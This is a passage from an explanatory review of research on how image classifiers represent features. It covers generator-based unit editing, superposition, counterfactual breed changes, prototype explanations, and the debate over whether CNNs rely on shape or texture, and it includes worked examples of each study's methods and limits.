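The supplement also applies the sparsity formula in this second way, with $k = 2{,}048$. A score near 1 then means that few units affect a part. Normally distributed changes centred on zero give a score of about 0.21. The tongue was among the sparsest labels and the head among the least sparse. The tongue's score may be partly due to the pictures, because if a dog's mouth is closed, only a unit that opens it can change the tongue's area.

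The linking network may also make features look more widely shared than they are, because the regression can divide an effect between correlated units.

Wehrheim and colleagues don't report the label sparsity of random mixtures of units, so it is unclear whether a few highly selective units among 2,048 are more than chance would produce. Comparing the single units with random directions, as Bau and colleagues did for AlexNet, would help show how unusual they are.

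### More features than units?

One explanation for mixed units is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. With 2,048 units, at most 2,048 directions can be at right angles to each other, so if the network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Reading out one feature then also picks up some of the others.

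One number can store two features well if they rarely occur together. In the simplest example from Shi and colleagues, a number $h$ is +1 if a picture shows a bird's beak, −1 if it shows a car's mirror, and 0 if it shows neither or both. If each appears independently in 5% of pictures, the rule "positive means beak, negative means mirror" fails only when both appear, in 0.25% of pictures. The rule captures about 95% of the variation in each feature, whereas the best linear formula captures only 50%.

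A linear linking network could therefore miss features that the classifier stores in this way. But the nonlinear links for ResNet-50 did no better, which suggests that the linear one missed little, at least among features large enough to affect the comparison.

Wehrheim and colleagues interpret their mixed clusters as a sign of superposition. But mixed units can also occur when there are no more features than units. Suppose two units represent pointed ears and curly fur in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the network can read each feature without interference. Yet raising the first unit by 1 makes the ears more pointed by 0.71 and the fur less curly by the same amount. Shi and colleagues use a rotation like this to show that mixed units alone aren't evidence of superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point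 about language models and calls superposition a hypothesis.

Units can also mix concepts in ways that a study of dogs would miss. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports that unit 1660 in the same layer of a ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To check whether the two share a visible feature, the researchers compared which units in the preceding layer contributed to each response. The two patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.47, just below the 0.5 threshold under which the researchers treated concepts as different.

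Hesse and colleagues then split each mixed unit into two by dividing its incoming connections. For pictures of the first concept, the first new unit averaged 114% of the original unit's activation and the second averaged −21%. For pictures of the second concept, the figures were −9% and 125%. So the two responses came largely from different connections. This could be superposition, but the paper also lists rotated directions as a possible cause.

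Hesse and colleagues expect superposition mainly between concepts that rarely occur together. Snouts, ears and heads appear together in almost every picture of a dog, so their overlap is less likely to come from superposition than from shared borders in the masks, rotated directions or correlations between the features themselves.

### Which units change the answer?

Wehrheim and colleagues call a unit class-relevant if altering it and redrawing the pictures changes the classifier's probability for the original breed by an average of more than 0.15 over 100 pictures. Most of these units were relevant to a single breed, but a few were relevant to several. Altering one of the shared units changed visible properties such as colour and snout length, and could change the predicted breed.

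The effects of all the units correlated strongly among the Chihuahua, Weimaraner and pug, but weakly between the schnauzer and the Border Collie. Even so, unit 1113 had a large effect on Chihuahuas but not on Weimaraners. A unit's effect also varied between pictures of the same breed.

No single unit reached the threshold for the Border Collie, so Wehrheim and colleagues describe this class as robust. But the classifier may have been more confident about Border Collies to begin with. The table shows how the same 2-point loss in the score difference affects a two-class classifier at different starting probabilities.

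| Starting probability | Score difference before | Score difference after | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +1.4 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | +4.6 | +2.6 | 0.93 |

The probability falls by 0.45 in the first case but only 0.06 in the second, so the unit would count as class-relevant only in the first. Reporting changes in the score as well would separate a unit's effect from the classifier's initial confidence.

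Several concepts may also each be enough to make the network answer "Border Collie", in which case removing one would change little. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore erase sets of concepts from a classifier's activations and look for the smallest sets whose removal changes the answer. For some pictures of ships, they had to erase both "bay" and "countryside" to change the answer, so erasing only one at a time would have suggested that neither mattered.

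The class-relevance test also doesn't isolate the unit's effect. If ResNet-50's weight for a unit is 0.5 and the unit's activation rises by 0.4, the direct effect on the class score is 0.2. If redrawing the picture changes the score by 3 points, most of that change must come from other units, so the test greatly overstates this unit's importance.

### From pug to Chihuahua

Since a decision usually depends on many units, Wehrheim and colleagues also change all of them at once. They look for a shift $\Delta r$ in the activations that turns one breed into another, by minimising

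$$L = -o_{\text{target}}(r+\Delta r) + \lambda_1\, o_{\text{orig}}(r+\Delta r) - \lambda_2 L_{\text{ID}}.$$

The first term falls as the score of the target breed rises, and the second falls as the score of the original breed drops. $L_{\text{ID}}$ is the cosine similarity between the generator codes before and after the shift:

$$L_{\text{ID}} = \frac{f(r)\cdot f(r+\Delta r)}{\lVert f(r)\rVert\,\lVert f(r+\Delta r)\rVert}.$$

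The similarity is 1 if the two codes point in the same direction, and it is meant to keep the dog recognisable as the same animal. The weights are $\lambda_1 = 0.6$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$. The table uses invented scores for a pug that becomes a Chihuahua as the similarity drops from 1 to 0.9.

| Term | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(Chihuahua score) | −4 | −16 | −12 |
| 0.6 × pug score | 10.8 | 3.6 | −7.2 |
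| −10 × similarity | −10 | −9 | +1 |
| Loss | −3.2 | −21.4 | −18.2 |

The loss has no term for the size of $\Delta r$, and cosine similarity ignores the length of the codes. The main limit on the change is the stopping rule, which ends the search once the classifier assigns the redrawn picture to the target breed or after 2,000 steps.

The search starts from a random shift, and Wehrheim and colleagues report that different starts lead to different solutions. The formula partly explains this, because the two scores depend on only two directions in the activations. If the generator's code has 512 coordinates, at least 1,536 independent directions have no effect on a linear link's output. Nothing in the formula makes gradient descent remove the parts of the random shift that affect neither the scores nor the code, although the full cycle through the generator and classifier removes them afterwards.

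They apply a shift in small steps and measure the dog in each picture. From pug to Chihuahua, ear area rises steadily, while luminance rises and then levels off after the predicted breed changes. From Border Collie to Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body get lighter around when the prediction changes. Most measures change smoothly, but a few change abruptly near that point.

The pictures just before and after the change of breed look almost identical, although the probability jumps. This happens because the softmax function can turn a gradual change in the scores into a sudden change in probability. In the invented example, the Chihuahua score minus the pug score goes from −14 to +10. The probability of "Chihuahua", compared with "pug" alone, rises from 10% to 90% as this difference goes from −2.2 to +2.2, which takes less than a fifth of the path.

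Any bend in the luminance curve, including the point where luminance stops rising, must come from the generator or the measurement. The activations move along a straight line in equal steps, so with a linear link the generator's code does too. The classifier helped to choose the direction, but it doesn't affect how quickly the fur gets lighter along it.

### Why the ears may not be the cause

A feature can change along the path without influencing the decision. For example, the generator may have learned that small dogs with narrow snouts usually have large ears, so it may draw larger ears whenever the snout gets narrower. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, attribute many unintended changes in counterfactual images to such correlations.

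Suppose one classifier uses only the ears and another only the snout. The values are the Chihuahua score minus the pug score.

| Picture | Classifier that uses ears | Classifier that uses snouts |
|---|---|---|
| Original pug | −2 | −2 |
| Pug with a Chihuahua's ears | +2 | −2 |
| Pug with a Chihuahua's snout | −2 | +2 |
| Both changes | +2 | +2 |

If the ears and snout change together, the path contains only the first and last pictures and mixtures of the two, and both classifiers give the same results. The two middle pictures would distinguish the classifiers, but the counterfactual search doesn't produce them. A researcher would have to look for a change in the generator's code that alters the ears without affecting the other measures.

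In one example from *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a ResNet-18 classified a single picture as a driveway with 69% confidence. Removing a concept from the activations did not change the predicted class, but adding another concept in its place changed it to "apartment building" with 22% confidence in one case and "runway" with 57% in another.

The supplement describes another way to compare breeds that starts with the generator. StyleGAN-XL draws two dogs from the same random numbers but with different breed labels, so they have similar poses and viewpoints. Wehrheim and colleagues then move gradually from one dog's code to the other's and record which of the classifier's units change most. Some of these units encoded colour or ear shape. More features change on this path because the method doesn't limit the size of the change. The path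 also reflects how the generator represents the two breeds, and the classifier may not use the same features.

### Scores from labelled attributes

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, measure changes in counterfactual images with trained attribute predictors instead of segmentation masks. For each attribute $a$, such as lipstick or wavy hair, a model $g_a$ predicts how likely it is that a picture has the attribute. The score for the change from $x$ to $x'$ is

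$$\phi_a = \frac{g_a(x')-g_a(x)}{\operatorname{diam}(Y_a)},$$

where $\operatorname{diam}(Y_a)$ is the range of values the attribute can take. For a yes-or-no attribute, it is 1. If an angle can vary by 180°, a change of 18° gets a score of 0.1. This puts all attributes on one scale, which is what the 45 pooled measures lack.

Goldwasser and Hooker applied the method to photographs of celebrities, which they first converted into StyleGAN3 codes. They fitted the attribute predictors to 10,000 of these codes and averaged the scores over 100 counterfactual images for each classifier. The classifiers for youth, attractiveness and gender all appeared to rely on make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows.

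But the scores can only describe attributes that have labels. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the hair became much shorter, but no score recorded this because hair length had no label. "Wavy hair" was the closest label and ranked high for that classifier. Similarly, a program with a label for fluffy ears but none for long ears might report a change in length as a change in fur. The segmentation method doesn't need a label for every change in an ear, but it can detect only changes that affect its five measures.

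Goldwasser and Hooker's scores also measure degree poorly, because most of them are based on yes-or-no labels. Like the curves for the pug and the Chihuahua, they show what changed along with the answer, which may not be what caused it.

### How far the results extend

All the results for dogs come from generated pictures. Wehrheim and colleagues note that generators don't yet capture the full diversity of real photographs, so a unit that responds to a rare ear shape might appear to do nothing. Goldwasser and Hooker used photographs, but this only partly avoids the problem, because StyleGAN3 reproduced some of the faces with different eyes, hair or profiles.

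Using similar breeds also affects the findings. Wehrheim and colleagues expect that a link trained on more diverse classes would mainly reveal larger differences, such as body shape. A unit that lengthens a Chihuahua's ears may therefore do something else in pictures of other animals or objects. The method doesn't work for vision transformers.

Wehrheim and colleagues knew of no benchmark for abstract features in single units, and there appears to be no published independent test of their results. The measurements could be tested on classifiers already known to rely on particular features. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) uses such a classifier, trained on pictures of a square on a background. The square's brightness is the relevant feature, but it correlates with the background's brightness, and the classifier learns to use the background because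 it covers more pixels. An equivalent test for dogs would train one classifier to depend on ear shape and another on fur, then check whether the measurements can distinguish them.

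## How far do a network's decisions depend on shape, texture and colour?

Researchers can also test a classifier without an image generator or a concept measure. They weaken one visual property throughout a picture, such as its colour or fine texture, and record how the network's response changes. Ordinary image filters can alter thousands of pictures this way without any labels. But "shape" and "texture" are much broader than pointed ears and curly fur, and researchers still disagree about whether CNNs depend more on shape or on texture.

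### Why do two patches match?

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, applied this approach to ProtoPNet, a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of pictures. ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB. A prototype is a patch of a training photograph, such as a pelican's beak. In a new photograph, the network finds the place whose activations are closest to the prototype's and turns the squared distance $d$ into a similarity,

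$$g = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weighted sum of these similarities gives the score for each species.

A user can see which two patches matched but not why. A pelican's beak might match because of its shape or because it is orange. Nauta and colleagues therefore make five altered versions of each photograph.

| Property | Change to the photograph |
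|---|---|
| Hue | Shift all the colours, so that a blue bird turns purple |
| Saturation | Mix the picture with a grey version of itself |
| Contrast | Mix the picture with a uniform grey of average brightness |
| Shape | Move the pixels along waves, so that outlines bend |
| Texture | Smooth away fine detail with a noise-removal filter |

A property's importance for one photograph is the original similarity minus the similarity after changing that property, $g - \hat g$, with both measured at the same place in the picture. If bending the outlines raises the distance from 0.1 to 0.3, the similarity falls from 2.4 to 1.5, so shape has an importance of 0.9.

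To describe a prototype in general, the program averages these differences over all the training photographs and gives each photograph $k$ a weight equal to its original similarity:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_k (g_k-\hat g_k)\,g_k}{\sum_k g_k}.$$

Without the weights, photographs that don't show the beak would pull the average towards zero. Suppose two photographs show the beak and eight don't. Similarity falls from 4 to 3 in each of the two and stays at 0.5 in each of the eight. The plain average of the falls is 0.2, and the weighted average is 0.67.

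ProtoPNet matched a patch of a Spotted Catbird to a patch of another species with a different colour. Texture, contrast and shape were important for the match and hue was not, which suggests that the network was responding to the dotted pattern rather than the green plumage a person might expect the prototype to stand for. For another prototype, which appeared to show webbed feet, hue mattered most, and the best matches from other species had red feet. A third prototype, which showed a red eye, also matched black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye.

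Nobody knows the correct importance scores for a trained network, so Nauta and colleagues checked whether the training and test photographs gave similar average scores. They report no significant difference, but their p-values are below $3.5^{-11}$, about one in a million, which would normally indicate a significant difference. Even if the averages were similar, that would show only that the scores are repeatable.

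The scores are also better for comparing prototypes than properties. Nauta and colleagues adjusted the strength of each change until all five moved the network's activations by the same average distance. If a network hardly responded to hue, they would have used a stronger change of hue. The scores could still show that one prototype depends on hue more than another, but not that the network as a whole depends on hue as much as on texture. Nauta and colleagues add that smoothing the texture may also slightly alter the shape.

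### A cat with an elephant's skin

An older experiment used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures to make 1,280 pictures, which ten people and four CNNs sorted into 16 categories, including cat, dog, elephant and bottle. The table covers only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

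| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture. They then redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on the redrawn pictures. It chose the shape in 81% of cases. The bias therefore came from the training pictures, not the network's design. However, the new network recognised only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard one.

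These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither category. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let CNNs choose from all the ImageNet categories, the CNNs recognised on average 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in Geirhos and colleagues' pictures. Restricting the choice of categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%, which makes the preference for texture look weaker.

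### Three objections

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that such a test shows which property a network follows when shape and texture conflict, but not how much it relies on each in an ordinary photograph. They also raise three objections to the experiment itself.

Their first objection is that the "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a network that chose "chair" may have recognised part of a chair.

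Second, style transfer covered both the object and the background with texture, while the shape appeared only once. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already tested the effect of this by replacing the backgrounds with white and gradually restoring the texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. Likewise, in Geirhos and colleagues' own control experiment, CNNs preferred texture less strongly when it was confined to the object's silhouette.

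The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The icons are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because other participants still showed a substantial preference for shape after Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore it.

### Removing one property at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts between categories by weakening one property at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, such as the outline of a whole dog, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, the shape of parts. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail more than strong edges by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. They removed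 colour by turning the pictures grey.

Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, in only one of its versions, and chose from a list of words instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and two ResNet-50 models kept. The models have the same architecture, but the second went through a longer, more varied training procedure.

| Weakened property | People | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, modern training |
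|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no built-in bias towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. Training and the task both made a large difference. ResNet-50s they trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

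The choice of photographs in the smaller test probably made the standard network look less dependent on texture than it usually is. Burgert and colleagues mostly selected the pictures that a ResNet-50 had recognised with the most confidence, and such pictures can lose some information before the network's answer changes. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with weakened texture and 24% with weakened local shape. Weakening local shape reduced accuracy more than weakening texture in 88% of the categories, but the loss from weakening texture was nearly twice as large as in the smaller test. Part of this increase may come from the finer categories, since a network that has to tell dog breeds apart may need details that it could ignore when recognising a dog.

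### How much does each change remove?

The 80% accuracy was measured on pictures that still had some of their texture. Burgert and colleagues measured the remaining texture by averaging two quantities, the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of the picture's energy in fine detail. On this index, the original picture scores 1, and the bilateral filter reduced the score to 0.52. A similar index for shape, based on edges, fell to 0.18 after 6-by-6 shuffling. The experiment therefore compared losing about half the texture with losing most of the shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the properties are continuous and interdependent, and that their filters reduce a property without eliminating it.

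Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the same edges over unshuffled pictures. With an 8-by-8 grid, the edges alone cut the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 54% of its original level, while real shuffling cut it to 7%. The edges could therefore account for about half of the loss, or two thirds for the ResNet-50 with modern training. The researchers didn't report this test for the 6-by-6 grid used in the main experiment.

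Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the comparison fairer in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They note that moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape index, although the picture still shows the same object. Instead of using that index, they measure how much harder the categories become to separate after a change to the pictures.

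Their program describes each picture with fixed formulas for patterns at several scales, then finds the directions that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered pictures. Along these directions, it divides the spread between the categories' averages by the spread within the categories. If this ratio is $J$, the damage done by a change is

$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

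For example, if $J$ falls from 4 to 3, the SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred the pictures to weaken texture and bent them to weaken shape, each at many strengths. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs they tested, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. They conclude that the networks depend more on texture than on shape.

This result differs from Burgert and colleagues' partly because Jiang and colleagues adjusted for damage and partly because they replaced both filters. Even before the adjustment, at a single fixed setting, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after bending. Jiang and colleagues' measurements show that the blur also weakened edges, so some of the loss may be due to lost shape information.

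The SDI may be unreliable. The program fits its directions to as many as 512 coordinates using 800 pictures, then measures $J_{\text{original}}$ on the same pictures. With so many coordinates, it could separate even randomly labelled pictures fairly well. An altered picture may then raise the SDI only because it differs from the pictures used in the fit. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the filters, networks, pictures and formulas they used.

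### What counts as texture?

Kim and colleagues avoided filters and conflicts by building a new set of pictures. They chose ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries, and prepared pictures that isolate the relevant property. A network scores 1 if it ranks the correct category first, 1/2 if it ranks it second and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. Its texture preference is its average score for textures divided by the sum of its average scores for textures and shapes.

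For ResNet-50, this preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on Geirhos and colleagues' pictures. People also found the new textures easier to identify. Agreement among 88 participants, measured by a version of kappa for many raters, was 0.80 for the new textures and 0.29 for the old ones. However, Kim and colleagues chose shapes and textures that both people and networks could recognise. A value near one half may therefore partly reflect how they balanced the pictures, and is weak evidence of how a network uses the two properties in a typical photograph.

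The studies also mean different things by "texture".

| Study | What counts as texture | Result for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | A region with similar statistics throughout, even a crowd of bottles | Chose texture in 78% of conflicts |
| Burgert and colleagues | Repeated patterns and fine surface detail | Lost more accuracy from shuffling parts than from smoothing |
| Jiang and colleagues | In practice, detail that a blur removes | Lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending |
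| Kim and colleagues | A pattern that repeats in patches of different sizes | Slightly favoured shape |

A Dalmatian's spotted coat is a texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, but Burgert and colleagues' test could count the spots as local shape. If the spots are 25 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture, they would remain visible after bilateral filtering, which averages over an area only about 12 pixels across. Shuffling the picture in a 6-by-6 grid, with squares 37 pixels wide, would cut through about nine in ten of them. If a network recognised Dalmatians by whole, round spots, smoothing might therefore affect it little and shuffling a lot, and the test would count the spots as local shape. The same could happen with a poodle's large curls, while the fine waves in another dog's coat would count as texture.

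Other tests distinguish a preference for shape from an ability to use it. Doshi and Konkle (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, made pairs of pictures from the same pieces, arranged to show two different objects. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, so it has to use the arrangement. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tested a network trained on pictures redrawn in the style of paintings, as was the network that had preferred shape in 81% of conflicts. When the researchers shuffled or rotated pieces of ordinary pictures, its accuracy fell about as much as a standard network's, so the training had not made it noticeably more dependent on how the pieces fit together.

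### From shape to ears

None of these results shows whether a classifier depends on pointed ears. Shuffling a picture disrupts the ears, snout, legs and outline together. The 60-pixel-tall ear from the earlier example would fit inside one square of the 3-by-3 grid, but the 6-by-6 grid would always cut it. We would expect a larger loss with the finer grid if the network used ears, but also if it used snouts or paws.

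The categories are also too broad to show how much a network depends on fur type. "Dog" is a single category in the main tests by Geirhos, Burgert and Jiang and their colleagues, so a network that mistakes a poodle for a schnauzer still gets the answer right. It could depend heavily on fur type to tell the two breeds apart without losing any accuracy in these tests. The analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet categories is more informative. It lists the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a dog with a wavy coat, among the categories that depend unusually strongly on texture. The coat is a plausible reason, but the filter also smooths the grass, the water and the dog's face, so the loss of those textures could explain the result too.

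A researcher could narrow the test by using a segmentation mask to change only one part. Bending the whole picture would make a classifier that uses only ears and one that uses only snouts both look "shape-based", while bending only the ears would tell them apart. Unlike changes made through a generator, these edits need no trained link or latent space. But a bent ear may look unnatural, and a network may respond to the distortion itself.

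Nauta and colleagues' method comes closer to this because it measures how well one prototype matches one place in the picture. For a prototype that shows an ear, their scores could indicate whether outline or colour matters more to the match than it does for other prototypes. But bending an ear changes its tip, width and droop at once, and a lower similarity shows only that the ear has become less like the prototype. To find out whether sharper tips raise the score for a breed, a researcher would need several versions of the same ear that differ only in how sharp the tip is, and people to confirm that this is the only difference.
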